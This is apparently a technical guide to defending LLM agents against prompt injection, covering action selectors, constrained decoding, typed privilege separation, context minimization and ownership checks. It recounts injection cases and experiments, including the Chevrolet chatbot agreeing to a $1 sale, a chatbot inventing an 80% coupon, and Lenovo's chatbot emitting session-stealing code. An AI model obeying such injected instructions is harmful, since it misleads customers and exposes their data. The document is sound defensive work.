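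ReversecLabs' *Secure LLM Agent Design Patterns* is a collection of small demonstration programs for the six designs, including two versions of the action selector. In the basic version, the model selects a predefined tool and can't write any text for the user. The extended version lets the model pass order numbers to the tools, but only those valid for the current user, so it has slots without the neighbour problem. ReversecLabs warns that the programs simplify the designs for teaching and are not ready for production.

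Bocklisch and colleagues describe a system that is related to the action-selector pattern but more elaborate. Rasa's software implements it under the name CALM. The developer writes flows, which are lists of steps for tasks such as transferring money. The model translates each message into a short series of commands, typically one to three, from a vocabulary of seven. These can start or cancel a flow, fill a slot, ask for clarification, hand the conversation to a person, or mark the message as small talk or a question for the knowledge base. Ordinary code then validates the commands and runs the flow, and the replies come from templates.

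According to Bocklisch and colleagues, this makes it impossible for a malicious user to override the business logic through prompt injection, because the commands can't modify the flows. That is plausible for the order of the steps, but it doesn't extend to the values in the slots. In their example, the recipient of a money transfer is a free-text slot. The system also departs from the pure pattern by giving the model a running transcript of the conversation, so any data that a template has displayed can be in the model's input when the next message arrives.

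The closest thing to a measurement is a September 2025 security assessment in which the company Lakera attacked two mock car-buying assistants built by Rasa. One used Rasa's flows. In the other, a language model with a tightly worded system prompt planned, called tools and wrote replies freely. Lakera rated the free-form agent's weaknesses "high" in all seven categories. It rated the flow-based agent's weaknesses "medium" for prompt injection, "low" in three categories and "none" in the other three, including information disclosure.

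Most of the flow-based agent's weaknesses came from an optional component that uses a language model to reword the templates. The testers could use it to change the language of a reply or make the assistant introduce itself under a false name. They also got a single message to trigger many flows, which an attacker could use to run up costs without exceeding a message limit. The shop's cap of three actions per message would contain those costs.

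The comparison probably overstates the flows' advantage. Rasa designed the evaluation and built both agents. The free-form agent's worst failure was to reveal another customer's credit score, but according to the assessment itself, no production system would give an agent unrestricted access to such data. An access check in the database would have prevented that leak in either design. Lakera also reported severity ratings and examples instead of attack success rates, so the results don't show how many attempts the flows withstood.

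No published experiment appears to have measured the pure pattern, with a fixed list of actions, no free text and no results returned to the model. The paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues contains none. A useful experiment could measure how often hostile messages trigger the most harmful action on a realistic list, or how often developers who try to follow the pattern leave a way for results to reach the model. Counting how often attackers trigger actions outside the list would be pointless, since the name check already blocks those actions.

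## How structured outputs hold a model to the allowed choices

The furniture shop's code checks the chosen action only after the model has finished writing. More generally, developers can require a structured output, which must fit a format they set in advance, and can enforce that format more or less strictly.

The format is usually JSON, a common way of writing data as named fields with values. A schema describes which fields, types and values the output may contain. With only three choices to keep it short, the shop's schema could look like this:

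```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "action": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["show_order_status", "open_returns_page", "none"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["action"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `action` field is an enum, so its value must come from the list. The last line of rules forbids any other field. A valid output is `{"action": "none"}`.

### Asking, checking and constraining

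The weakest method is to describe the format in the prompt. A model will often comply, but a customer's message can override this instruction like any other. Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), an older GPT-4 model scored below 40% on a test of complex schemas, and a newer model trained to follow such schemas scored 93%.

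A stronger method is to validate the finished output with ordinary code, discard it if it fails, and perhaps ask the model again. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, recommends this for JSON mode, an older setting that guarantees valid JSON but not a particular schema. If each output had an independent 7% chance of failing, three in a row would fail about 0.03% of the time. Under attack, the failures wouldn't be independent, because a hijacked model might write prose every time. The code would then have to stop retrying and show the customer a fixed message.

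The third method, constrained decoding, prevents the model from generating any token that would break the format. This raised the newer model's score in OpenAI's test from 93% to 100%.

For security, validation is nearly as good as constrained decoding, because both stop outputs that don't match the schema from reaching the rest of the application. Constrained decoding mainly avoids retries. The shop should still validate outputs itself even with constrained decoding, because the providers' guarantees have exceptions.

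### How constrained decoding works

A program called an engine runs alongside the model and limits its choice of tokens.

1. The engine converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that can build every valid output and nothing else. For the shop, the rules call for an opening brace, the field name `action`, a colon, one of the listed names in quotation marks, and a closing brace.
2. While the model generates, a parser keeps track of where the output has got to in the grammar. This position is the parser state. After `{"action": "show_`, for example, the parser is partway through a name.
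3. From the state, the engine works out which tokens could come next. It records them in a mask, a list with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary, 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The engine sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. It then picks the next token from these new probabilities.
5. The parser moves to its new state, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete.

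Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, write the masking step as

`α̃ = m(S) ⊙ α`

where `S` is the sequence of tokens so far, `α` holds the model's values for every possible next token, `m(S)` is the mask, and `⊙` multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If `p(v)` is the model's original probability for token `v`, the new probability is

`p̃(v) = m(v) p(v) / Σ m(w) p(w)`

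where the sum runs over every token `w` in the vocabulary. Many engines work with the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, describe setting the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of exactly zero.

Willard and Louf illustrate the method with a format for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, the mask forbids only `A`. If the model produces `.2`, the number already has its decimal point, so the mask allows only `42` and `1`. If the model produces `1` instead, the mask again forbids only `A`.

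A real model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and testing each one at every step would be slow. Willard and Louf therefore compute in advance which tokens each state allows, so the engine only has to look them up. They begin with finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states and are enough for a list of action names. Formats with brackets nested to any depth need a context-free grammar and a parser that tracks which brackets are still open.

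XGrammar-2 is a recent engine for agents whose tools change from one request to the next. In one test, it prepared a set of tools in about 10 milliseconds, while its predecessor took more than a second. Generating tool calls with it was at most 6% slower than without constraints. This speed makes it more practical to give each customer a different schema, such as one that lists only her open orders.

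Li and colleagues' engine also allows free text until the model writes a tag that begins a tool call, and enforces a schema only from there to the end of the call. That suits a chat agent, but it isn't enough for an action selector, because a hijacked model could promise the customer a discount in free text and never begin a call. To prevent this, the shop would have to apply its schema to the whole output or force the model to call a tool. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes two settings that together guarantee a tool call and inputs that fit the schema.

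### A valid format and a wrong choice

The mask removes the options the developer has forbidden, but it doesn't help the model choose among the rest. Suppose an agent has only two actions, `start_return` and `order_status`, each a single token. A customer's message has hijacked the model, which now gives a probability of 0.97 to tokens that begin free text, 0.02 to `start_return` and 0.01 to `order_status`.

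1. The mask allows only the two actions, whose probabilities add up to 0.03.
2. The engine divides each by this total. `start_return` gets 0.02 / 0.03, or about 0.67, and `order_status` gets 0.01 / 0.03, or about 0.33.

The output is now certain to have the right format, and there is a two-in-three chance that it opens a return.

Constrained decoding does worse here than a simple check. If the code checked the output and gave up if the output was invalid, it would run an action only 3% of the time, or about 9% with up to three tries (`1 − 0.97³ ≈ 0.09`). With the mask, it always runs one, even though the failure would usually have been harmless without it.

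Adding `none` to the list gives the model a valid way to decline, although a hijacked model may give that option very little probability too. The option also helps when honest customers ask about something else. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to fit the schema and may invent values if the input is unrelated to the schema. The prompt should therefore specify what to return in that case.

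A skilled attacker would try to make `start_return` the model's most likely output rather than aim for free text. No method of enforcing the format would stop her, because `start_return` is a valid output.

Even without an attacker, an output can match the required form and still be wrong. Willard and Louf prompted GPT-2, a small early model, for the year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born, and allowed only four-digit years beginning with 19. The model generated 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

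Real action names usually take several tokens, which causes a further difficulty. The mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but ignores how likely the model is to finish that output. Suppose the model gives 0.02 to `show` and 0.01 to `open`. After `show`, it would go on to a valid name only 1% of the time, while after `open` it would always do so. Without a mask, about 98% of its valid outputs would begin with `open`:

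`0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02 × 0.01) ≈ 0.98`

With the mask, two thirds of the outputs begin with `show`, and the model then has to finish a name it would rarely have chosen. Nine of the furniture shop's twelve actions begin with `show_` or `open_`, so the shop might do better with action names that each start with a different token.

### How much a field can carry

An attacker may be able to pass instructions through one model's output to another model that reads it. How easily they can do this depends on the fields in the first model's output schema.

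A field with `N` possible values carries at most `log₂ N` bits of information. An enum with 8 values carries at most 3 bits, because `2³ = 8`. Plain English text uses 95 printable characters, so each character carries up to `log₂ 95`, or about 6.57 bits, and 200 characters carry up to about 1,314 bits.

| Field | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 2 | 1 bit |
| Enum with 8 values | 8 | 3 bits |
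| Whole number from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Eight-digit order number | 100 million | 26.6 bits |
| 30 letters, digits or underscores | 63³⁰ | 179 bits |
| 200 printable characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 bits |

The number of bits is only a rough guide to the danger, because it also matters who wrote the words. With an enum, the developer wrote every value, and the attacker can at most influence which one the next model receives. With a free-text field of 200 characters, the attacker may be able to send that model two or three sentences of her own in valid JSON.

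A tight limit on length makes it harder to pass an injection through a structured output. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a coding agent that needs information from documentation written by strangers. A model without tools reads the documentation and converts it into a strict description of the available functions, with method names of at most 30 characters. The agent sees only this description. They argue that an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion if the format is strict enough, but a 30-character method name can still hold a short command, such as `move_the_sofa_to_friday_please`. They also argue that a format with no open-ended text leaves no room for an injection.

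An integer of unlimited length can also carry text, for example by encoding each letter as two digits, and so can a long enough list of enum values. Such an attack is less likely to work because the next model would have to decode the message before following it. Setting a range for each number and a maximum length for each list avoids the problem with little downside.

### Passing only typed values between models

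Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built three agents around this idea. In each one, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot choose actions. A privileged model chooses them without reading that text. In earlier designs, the privileged model could not read anything the quarantined model produced. Jacob and colleagues let it read values of four types: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and enums. They keep lists short to prevent the kind of encoding described above, and enforce the schema with the providers' structured-output features.

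The first agent shops on a simulated website. The attacker plants a command in a customer review of the right product, instructing the agent to leave the page and buy something else. In the defended version, the quarantined model turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews.

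The second agent arranges meetings by email, and the person it writes to tries to obtain the user's private calendar. The quarantined model turns the email thread into a short list of time slots chosen from a fixed set. It can also store a description of the meeting, which the application copies into the calendar without passing it to the privileged model.

The third agent repairs software, and the attacker inserts a command asking for an extra file into a bug report. The privileged model receives the type of bug, the expected size of the repair and a list of suspicious places in the code, each with a file number, line numbers and a role from a fixed list. It also receives a plan from a planning model that was given only these values, but it never receives the report itself.

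| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks successful, undefended | Attacks successful, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The attack figures are shares of attacked tasks. For the shopping agent, they count only products it had found when not under attack. The small gains in the first two rows are three requests out of 500 and one email thread out of 100, so they are probably due to chance.

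The bug-fixing agent succeeded on about a third fewer tasks. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, which come from real bug reports whose wording often matters for the repair. Converting a review or a list of free afternoons into numbers and enums seems to lose much less useful information than converting an explanation of why a program crashes.

Each experiment used a single fixed attack text, so the zeros alone are weak evidence. The design is better evidence because it gives the attacker's words no path to the privileged model. False values can still get through. A dishonest review can earn a 10 for support, and a misleading bug report can send the agent to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem that their method doesn't solve.

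### JSON that still contains free text

Another experiment shows that JSON achieves little if its fields are open. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested an email assistant on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants wrote emails to make an assistant send unauthorised messages. Of 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked in the challenge, only 649 (2.83%) succeeded against an undefended agent based on GPT-5-mini.

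They then tested two defences on those 649 attacks, separately and together. The first required the agent to write its summary as JSON, with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. The second, isolation, split the work between a reader agent, which saw the emails but could only store a summary, and an actor agent, which could send email but saw only that summary.

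| Defence | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| JSON formatting alone | 92 | 14.18% |
| Isolation alone | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

With formatting alone, the agent that read the hostile email could also send messages, so an attack could trigger the sending tool directly. The agent's summaries could also contain instructions. When Cheng and Tsao combined both defences, 63.7% of the injections still leaked into the reader's summaries. A checker searched these summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common attack phrases, but it only recorded what it found and let every summary through. The actor received the leaked content but never acted on it in this test.

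The comparison probably makes all three versions look somewhat more effective than they are. Cheng and Tsao chose the 649 attacks because each had succeeded once against the undefended agent. Models choose tokens partly at random, so some of these attacks might have failed on a second run even without a defence. The difference between two successes and none is also too small to show that JSON improved on isolation alone. With no successes in 649 independent tries, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. Cheng and Tsao also did not test adaptive attacks, such as emails written specifically to work even after being summarised.

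An output that can only be one of twelve action names cannot contain a summary of the attacker's email, so the 14.18% does not estimate how often an enum would fail.

### When the user is the attacker

Both experiments tested indirect injection, with attacks in reviews, emails and bug reports. Jacob and colleagues assume that the user's request is trustworthy, and Cheng and Tsao's attackers wrote the emails rather than the user's request. Neither experiment measured how often direct injection succeeds.

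The argument about formats still applies when the customer is hostile. If a second model receives only an enum value, the customer's wording cannot reach it through that input.

The protection from isolation carries over less well. In the email experiment, an attack needed the actor to do something the user had never asked for, but a hostile customer is the user and can ask for the harmful action directly. If she requests a stranger's order, a reader that summarises her message accurately will pass the request on, and the actor may carry it out. The typed version has the same weakness, because `start_return` is a permitted value and may be what she wants.

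### Support from the main providers

OpenAI introduced schema enforcement in August 2024 and now recommends it over JSON mode wherever a model supports it. Anthropic followed with a public test version in November 2025, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), and made it generally available in February 2026. The feature now works with all Claude models. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* covers the same technique for the arguments of tool calls. Gemini models can also follow a schema the developer supplies, and Google's *Structured outputs* lists sorting text into predefined categories among the uses, much as an action selector does with requests.

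The shop's own code still needs to check the output. Both OpenAI and Anthropic warn that a model may refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal may not fit the schema. An output can also be cut off when it reaches its maximum length. The provider reports both cases, and the shop can treat either one as `none`. It shouldn't try to repair incomplete JSON, since the repair could produce an action that the model never fully output.

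Anthropic's current guide, *Structured outputs*, warns that an enum value may come back with different capitalisation and no error message. The change usually affects the first letter of a word after a space, so names without spaces, such as `show_order_status`, are unlikely to be affected. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalisation when comparing values, and to avoid values that differ only in capitalisation.

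A model can also keep producing valid output until it reaches the token limit. In a 2024 comment quoted by Willison, OpenAI's Ted Sanders described rare cases in which a confused model does this. The customer may wait a minute, and the developer pays for the useless tokens. A schema with a single enum leaves much less room for this than one with a free-text field.

The providers also enforce different parts of a schema. OpenAI's standard models support minimum and maximum values for numbers, but its fine-tuned models don't. Anthropic's service doesn't support these or limits on string length, and it rejects schemas that contain them. Most of its programming libraries move the limit into the field's description, where it is only a request to the model. Some then check the finished response against the original limit. According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, its platform ignores an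 unsupported field and processes the request anyway. This is riskier because a developer might believe that a limit is in force when nothing enforces it.

Research has found that a schema can carry hostile instructions, so only the developer should be able to supply or change it. Anthropic's service adds a system prompt explaining the expected format to the model, so a schema can influence what the model reads as well as which tokens it may produce. The shop should therefore be careful about filling an enum with text written by others, such as product names from outside sellers.

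Short codes avoid this problem. If a customer can choose among her open orders, the enum could contain `order_1`, `order_2` and `order_3`, and the shop's software could match each code to a real order. The schema then stays the same for every customer, so the provider only has to prepare it once. Codes also keep personal details out of the schema. Anthropic stores schemas separately from messages for up to 24 hours after their last use, and tells developers not to put protected health information in schemas.

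### Whether the format makes answers worse

Developers disagree about whether format constraints reduce the quality of a model's answers. Some worry that a model that has to start with a brace can't first work through the problem in writing, or that the mask may push it towards an output it would otherwise have avoided, as in the example with `show` and `open`. Supporters reply that a program can't use an answer in the wrong format, however good its content, and that constraints make many such answers usable.

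Li and colleagues ran four Llama models on a standard test of tool calling, with and without XGrammar-2, and their results favour the supporters.

| Model | Valid format, unconstrained | Correct calls, unconstrained | Correct calls, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.1% | 6.1% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7% | 33.1% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 59.5% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.9% | 45.6% | 86.4% |

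With constraints, every call had a valid format, but the largest model still got more than 13% of its calls wrong, even with nobody attacking it.

Most of the improvement seems to come from fixing the format of calls. Assuming every correct call also had a valid format, about 88% of the largest model's valid calls were correct without constraints, compared with 86% with them. For the 8B model, the share fell from 89% to 81%. The constraints may have caused this drop, but the calls that the model formatted correctly without them were probably also the easier ones.

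The engine's own developers got these results on models that are now old, and today's best models make far fewer formatting mistakes. The test also covers tool calls rather than long problems, where stopping the model from writing out its reasoning would presumably do more harm. Li and colleagues also report trouble with a competing engine, llguidance, which produced empty outputs with one small model and made another drift from English into other languages. Some losses may therefore come from a particular engine rather than from constraints in general.

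A common compromise is to give the model a field for its reasoning before the field for its answer. OpenAI suggested this in 2024 as a way to improve the final answer. The reasoning has to come first because the model generates the fields in order, and an explanation written after the choice can't affect it. Anthropic's service puts required fields before optional ones, so the reasoning field has to be marked as required as well as listed first. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. Models that reason before they answer may not need the field, since an engine such as XGrammar-2 can apply different rules to the reasoning and to the output.

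An explanation field allows free text again, and a hijacked model can fill it with anything. The shop's code would have to discard that text or keep it only for staff, and never show it to the customer or pass it to another model. Choosing among twelve actions takes little reasoning, so the shop could start without the field and add it only if tests on real requests show that it reduces wrong choices.

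## Keeping the user's text out of the reply

An agent can choose a harmless action and still send a harmful reply. Suppose the furniture shop keeps its twelve actions but finds its templates stiff, so it lets the model write the replies. A customer's message leads the model to choose `show_promotions`, the code fetches this week's offers, and the model runs a second time to present them in a friendly paragraph. If the customer's message is still in the model's input, it can make the reply confirm a discount that doesn't exist, insult the shop or link to a stranger's website.

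### What such replies have cost

In December 2023, the California car dealership Chevrolet of Watsonville had a ChatGPT-based chatbot on its website. VentureBeat's *A Chevy for $1* describes how the developer Chris Bakke instructed it to call every answer a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. Bakke then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe, which normally starts at $58,195, and the chatbot accepted. The dealership didn't honour the deal, and it shut the chatbot down after the exchange went viral, according to an article in the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet Dealer Chatbot Agrees to Sell Tahoe for $1* (2023).

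Horwitz (2023), the head of the company that supplied the Chevrolet chatbot, counted 3,000 attempts to make it say silly things and wrote in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* that 99% of them failed. About 30 therefore succeeded, and a single screenshot was enough to make the news. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this a "screenshot attack" and cite the Chevrolet case as an example. They add that in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, a chatbot may break advertising rules merely by mentioning a competitor.

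Such an attack doesn't always do much damage. The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* reports that someone got the clothing company Gap's chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, and that Sierra, which supplied the chatbot, apologised to Gap. According to EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra said that the attacker had attacked over a dozen of its clients' agents, and that its abuse detection had stopped all the other attempts but failed on Gap's agent because of a mistake in that agent's settings. Sierra corrected the settings, and the chatbot stayed online with little fallout.

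A case from February 2026 is closer to the furniture shop's problem, though it rests on one business owner's Reddit post. In Hinojosa's retelling, *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a customer of a small British business spent an hour talking its chatbot into larger and larger discounts. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot made up a coupon code. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Although the checkout had correctly refused the discount, the owner still had to deal with a customer who had the chatbot's promise in writing.

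Whether a company must honour such a promise may depend on how the customer got it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers could apply for them after travelling. The same reply linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The passenger hadn't attacked the chatbot, and the ruling relied on the finding that it was reasonable to trust it. A customer who spent an hour extracting a discount from a chatbot would probably find it harder to argue that they had reasonably trusted its answer.

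### Links and code in the reply

A reply can also leak a customer's data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attacker who tricks a customer into pasting a malicious message into the chat. The message makes the agent look up her data and write a link with the data in its address. If she clicks the link, her browser sends the data to the attacker's server. An image can be worse, because many chat windows load images automatically, without a click.

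In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews demonstrated a related flaw in Lena, Lenovo's support chatbot. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) reports that a single 400-character message was enough to exploit it. The chatbot's reply contained malicious web code, and BetaNews' *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot had weakness that let attackers hijack sessions* explains that a browser displaying the reply could send an attacker its session cookies, the small pieces of data that keep someone logged in. If the conversation passed to a human support agent, the attacker could obtain that employee's cookies too. Lenovo has since taken steps to protect its systems.

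Web developers have long known how to prevent this flaw. The website must display the reply as plain text, so the browser never runs any code in it. The shop can also remove images and any links that don't lead to its own site. But these measures don't block a false promise written in ordinary words.

### Deleting the message before the reply

Context minimization, the last of the six designs by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, removes text from the model's input once that text is no longer needed. In their example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and tries to make it offer a large discount. The model translates the request into a database query for the latest offers, and the application then deletes the customer's message before the model writes the answer.

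In the furniture shop, the code could look like this:

```
handle(session, message):
    query = choose(ACTION_LIST, message)
    if query not in ACTIONS:
        return NO_MATCH_TEMPLATE
    result = ACTIONS[query](session.customer_id)
    return write_reply(query, result)
```

Both `choose` and `write_reply` call a language model, possibly the same one, but only `choose` receives the message. A customer might falsely claim that the manager promised her 80% off and demand written confirmation.

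1. The first call receives her message and the list of actions. It returns `show_promotions`, the closest match.
2. The code finds the name on its list and fetches the current offers. This week there is only one, 10% off garden chairs until Sunday.
3. The code starts a new call with an empty history. It supplies the shop's instructions for writing replies, the name `show_promotions` and the offer. It leaves out her message and anything else the model wrote during the first call.
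4. The model writes that garden chairs are 10% off until Sunday.

The second call doesn't mention the manager or the 80%, so the model has no claim to confirm. If she takes a screenshot, it will show an offer open to everyone. If her message had asked for a link to another website, the second call wouldn't include that address either.

The reason this works is easier to see in symbols. Let `x` be the message, `u` the logged-in customer, `q` the query, `d` the result and `r` the reply:

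`q = choose(x)`

`d = fetch(q, u)`

`r = write(q, d)`

The message appears only in the first line. If the database stays the same, any two messages that lead to the same `q` give the second call the same input. There are thirteen possible values of `q`, counting "none", so her message can pass at most `log₂ 13`, or about 3.7 bits, into the reply. In the ordinary design, the last line would be `r = write(x, q, d)`, and she could pass on as much as she typed.

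This limit holds only if the code deletes every copy of her words. That includes her earlier messages, since she could otherwise put the false promise in one message and ask about promotions in the next. It also includes any reasoning the model wrote while choosing the action, which may contain her words. A free-text field in the query would also let the promise through, so the shop should build the query from fixed fields.

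The customer's words can also return through the result. In a post on the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison says he is slightly confused by the action-selector pattern, but thinks it is safe if the returned data cannot include any text from the original prompt. A search function that answers "No results for" and repeats the search term would fail this test. An order record with a delivery note might fail too, because the customer could have typed instructions into the note last week. It is safer for the shop to return only text written by its own staff, along with numbers and dates.

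The second call can make mistakes even with clean input. The model could misread the offer and extend it to all garden furniture. Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong advice without any attack, so deleting the passenger's question would not necessarily have prevented the error.

The customer also gets less specific answers. If she asks which offer would suit a small balcony, the second call's input doesn't mention the balcony, so the call can only list the offers.

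### How much of a patient's story to keep

The model's first output may itself contain the attack, and in medicine it is hard to avoid making that output detailed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a chatbot that acts as an intermediary between patients and a doctor. A model summarises the patient's symptoms and searches a medical database. If it finds no suitable answer, it asks a doctor for a diagnosis. It then explains the result to the patient in plain language.

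They assume that the database and the doctor are trustworthy. The attacker is a patient who wants the chatbot to say something false or inappropriate, apparently on the doctor's behalf. Their three designs all delete the patient's original message before the model writes the explanation, but differ in what they do with the summary.

| Input for the explanation | What the attacker can still influence | What the patient loses |
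|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and free-text summary | The explanation, through instructions copied into the summary, and the diagnosis | Any detail missing from the summary |
| Diagnosis only | The summary, and through it the diagnosis | An explanation that responds to her own account |
| Diagnosis and summary in fixed fields | The values in the fields, and through them the diagnosis | Symptoms that don't fit the fields |

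A doctor reading a free-text summary would probably notice an obviously malicious instruction among the symptoms, but a database search would not detect it. Attackers can also hide text in characters that a model can process but that don't show up on a screen, so even an attentive doctor may miss it.

Deleting the summary as well closes that route, as long as the diagnosis doesn't repeat the patient's words, as it would if the doctor pasted in part of the summary. It also makes the explanation less personal. If the patient mentioned that she has to fly on Friday, the model can't tell her what the diagnosis means for the flight unless the doctor included that.

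Fixed fields might record the part of the body, the severity from 0 to 10 and the number of days since the symptom began. With no free text, the summary can't carry an injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect it to stay nearly as useful, as long as a rigid format can describe the symptoms, which is a big assumption. A patient who feels an electric shock run down her spine whenever she bends her neck might end up as "back, 6, 14 days", and the doctor wouldn't learn that bending her neck triggers it. A longer list of fields would help, but someone has to think of the right ones beforehand.

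A developer could also combine the last two designs by using fixed fields for the search and deleting them before the explanation. With any of these designs, a patient can still lie about her symptoms and get a wrong diagnosis, as she could with a human doctor.

### True quotations, missing warnings

If a wrong sentence could be illegal or dangerous, the developer may not want the model to write any of the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their official leaflets. Depending on the country, the law may forbid the chatbot to use any other source. Even advising a patient to ask her doctor could then be a problem if the leaflet doesn't say to. If the leaflet mentions a slight chance of nausea, a flat "no" to a question about nausea is also unacceptable.

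Asking the model to cite the leaflet isn't enough, because the model still writes the answer and a user can get it to write an illegal one. A filter in front of the model may not be enough either. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* describes how the consultancy's testers got past the filter of a client's chatbot and made it give inaccurate information about drugs.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that the model only find the relevant passages, which the application then displays. The safest way to build this is to number the passages and have the model return their numbers, so that ordinary code copies the text. Every sentence on the screen then comes from the leaflet, so no message can make the chatbot invent a dose or praise a competitor.

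A user can still influence which sentences appear. Suppose passage 4 contains the usual dose of a medicine and passage 9 contains a warning that people with kidney disease should not take it. If a message causes the model to leave out passage 9, the reply will be an accurate quotation that could still hurt someone. This matters most if the user pasted the message from elsewhere without understanding it, but a model can also omit a warning without an attack.

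The developer also can't review every possible answer in advance. If the leaflet has 40 passages and the model may choose any combination, there are `2⁴⁰`, or about 1.1 trillion, possible selections. It would be more practical for the code to attach the full list of warnings to every answer, whichever passages the model picked. No message could then remove the warnings, although patients would have more to read and some would skip them.

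The paper also mentions a more user-friendly variant, in which a model summarises the selected passages without receiving the user's question. The user then can't dictate the wording, but the model might still summarise "a slight chance of nausea" as "no nausea", an error that exact quotation rules out.

### Templates instead of a second call

The furniture shop's original templates avoid the second model call, so the customer influences only which template she gets. The model can't misstate an offer because it never writes about one. The reply also arrives sooner and costs less because the model runs once per message instead of twice.

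Adding a model afterwards to make the templates sound more natural can remove much of this protection, as it did for the flow-based car-buying assistant that Lakera attacked. If the shop wants such a model, it should at least keep the customer's messages out of the model's input.

Templates require someone to foresee what customers will need and write the replies in every language the shop supports. They work well for opening hours and delivery dates, but badly for results that need interpreting, such as a long assembly manual or a comparison of two sofas. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest context minimization for these cases.

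For material that rarely changes, the shop could also have a model write the text before any customer asks, so that no customer's message can affect the wording. The model could write a short summary of each assembly manual, which an employee would correct and store as a fixed reply. That wouldn't work for a question about a customer's three open orders, where the shop would have to choose between a plain list and a second call.

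## Permission checks on the chosen action and its arguments

None of the furniture shop's twelve actions takes an argument, so a customer who wants to return a sofa only gets a link to a form. Suppose the shop adds an action called `start_return`, which takes an order number and opens the return directly. A customer gives her neighbour's order number. The model's output is valid JSON, the action is on the list and the number has the required eight digits, so the shop opens a return that the neighbour didn't request.

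She may not even need an injection, because a model that obeys its system prompt still can't verify that the order is hers.

### How a deputy gets confused

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains where the term comes from. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, offered a compiler that let users name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission. The output overwrote the billing records.

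The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular file. The shop's agent has the same problem. It uses the shop's permission to open whichever order number the customer supplies, and its request to the database identifies only the shop's account as the sender.

Tymshare first let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't have passed one to the compiler.

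Short codes such as `order_1` work in a similar way. They stand only for the logged-in customer's own orders, so none of them refers to the neighbour's. An ordinary order number identifies an order without showing who may use it, so the program has to check that separately.

### One return, before and after

In a careless version of the new action, the model supplies the order number and the amount, and the code trusts both:

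```
start_return(args):
    order = db.find_order(args.order_id)
    open_return(order, refund=args.amount)
```

Web developers know this flaw well. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* describes attackers who replace the ID of their own record with someone else's. It comes first in OWASP's ranking of risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call each other, according to *Enforce object level authorization*, which recommends making the ownership check part of the database query. A safer version of the action could look like this:

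```
start_return(session, args):
    order = db.query("SELECT * FROM orders
                      WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
                     args.order_id, session.customer_id)
    if order is None:                  return NOT_FOUND
    if not returnable(order):          return NOT_RETURNABLE
    if too_many_returns(session):      return SEND_TO_STAFF
    if order.price > 500:              return SEND_TO_STAFF
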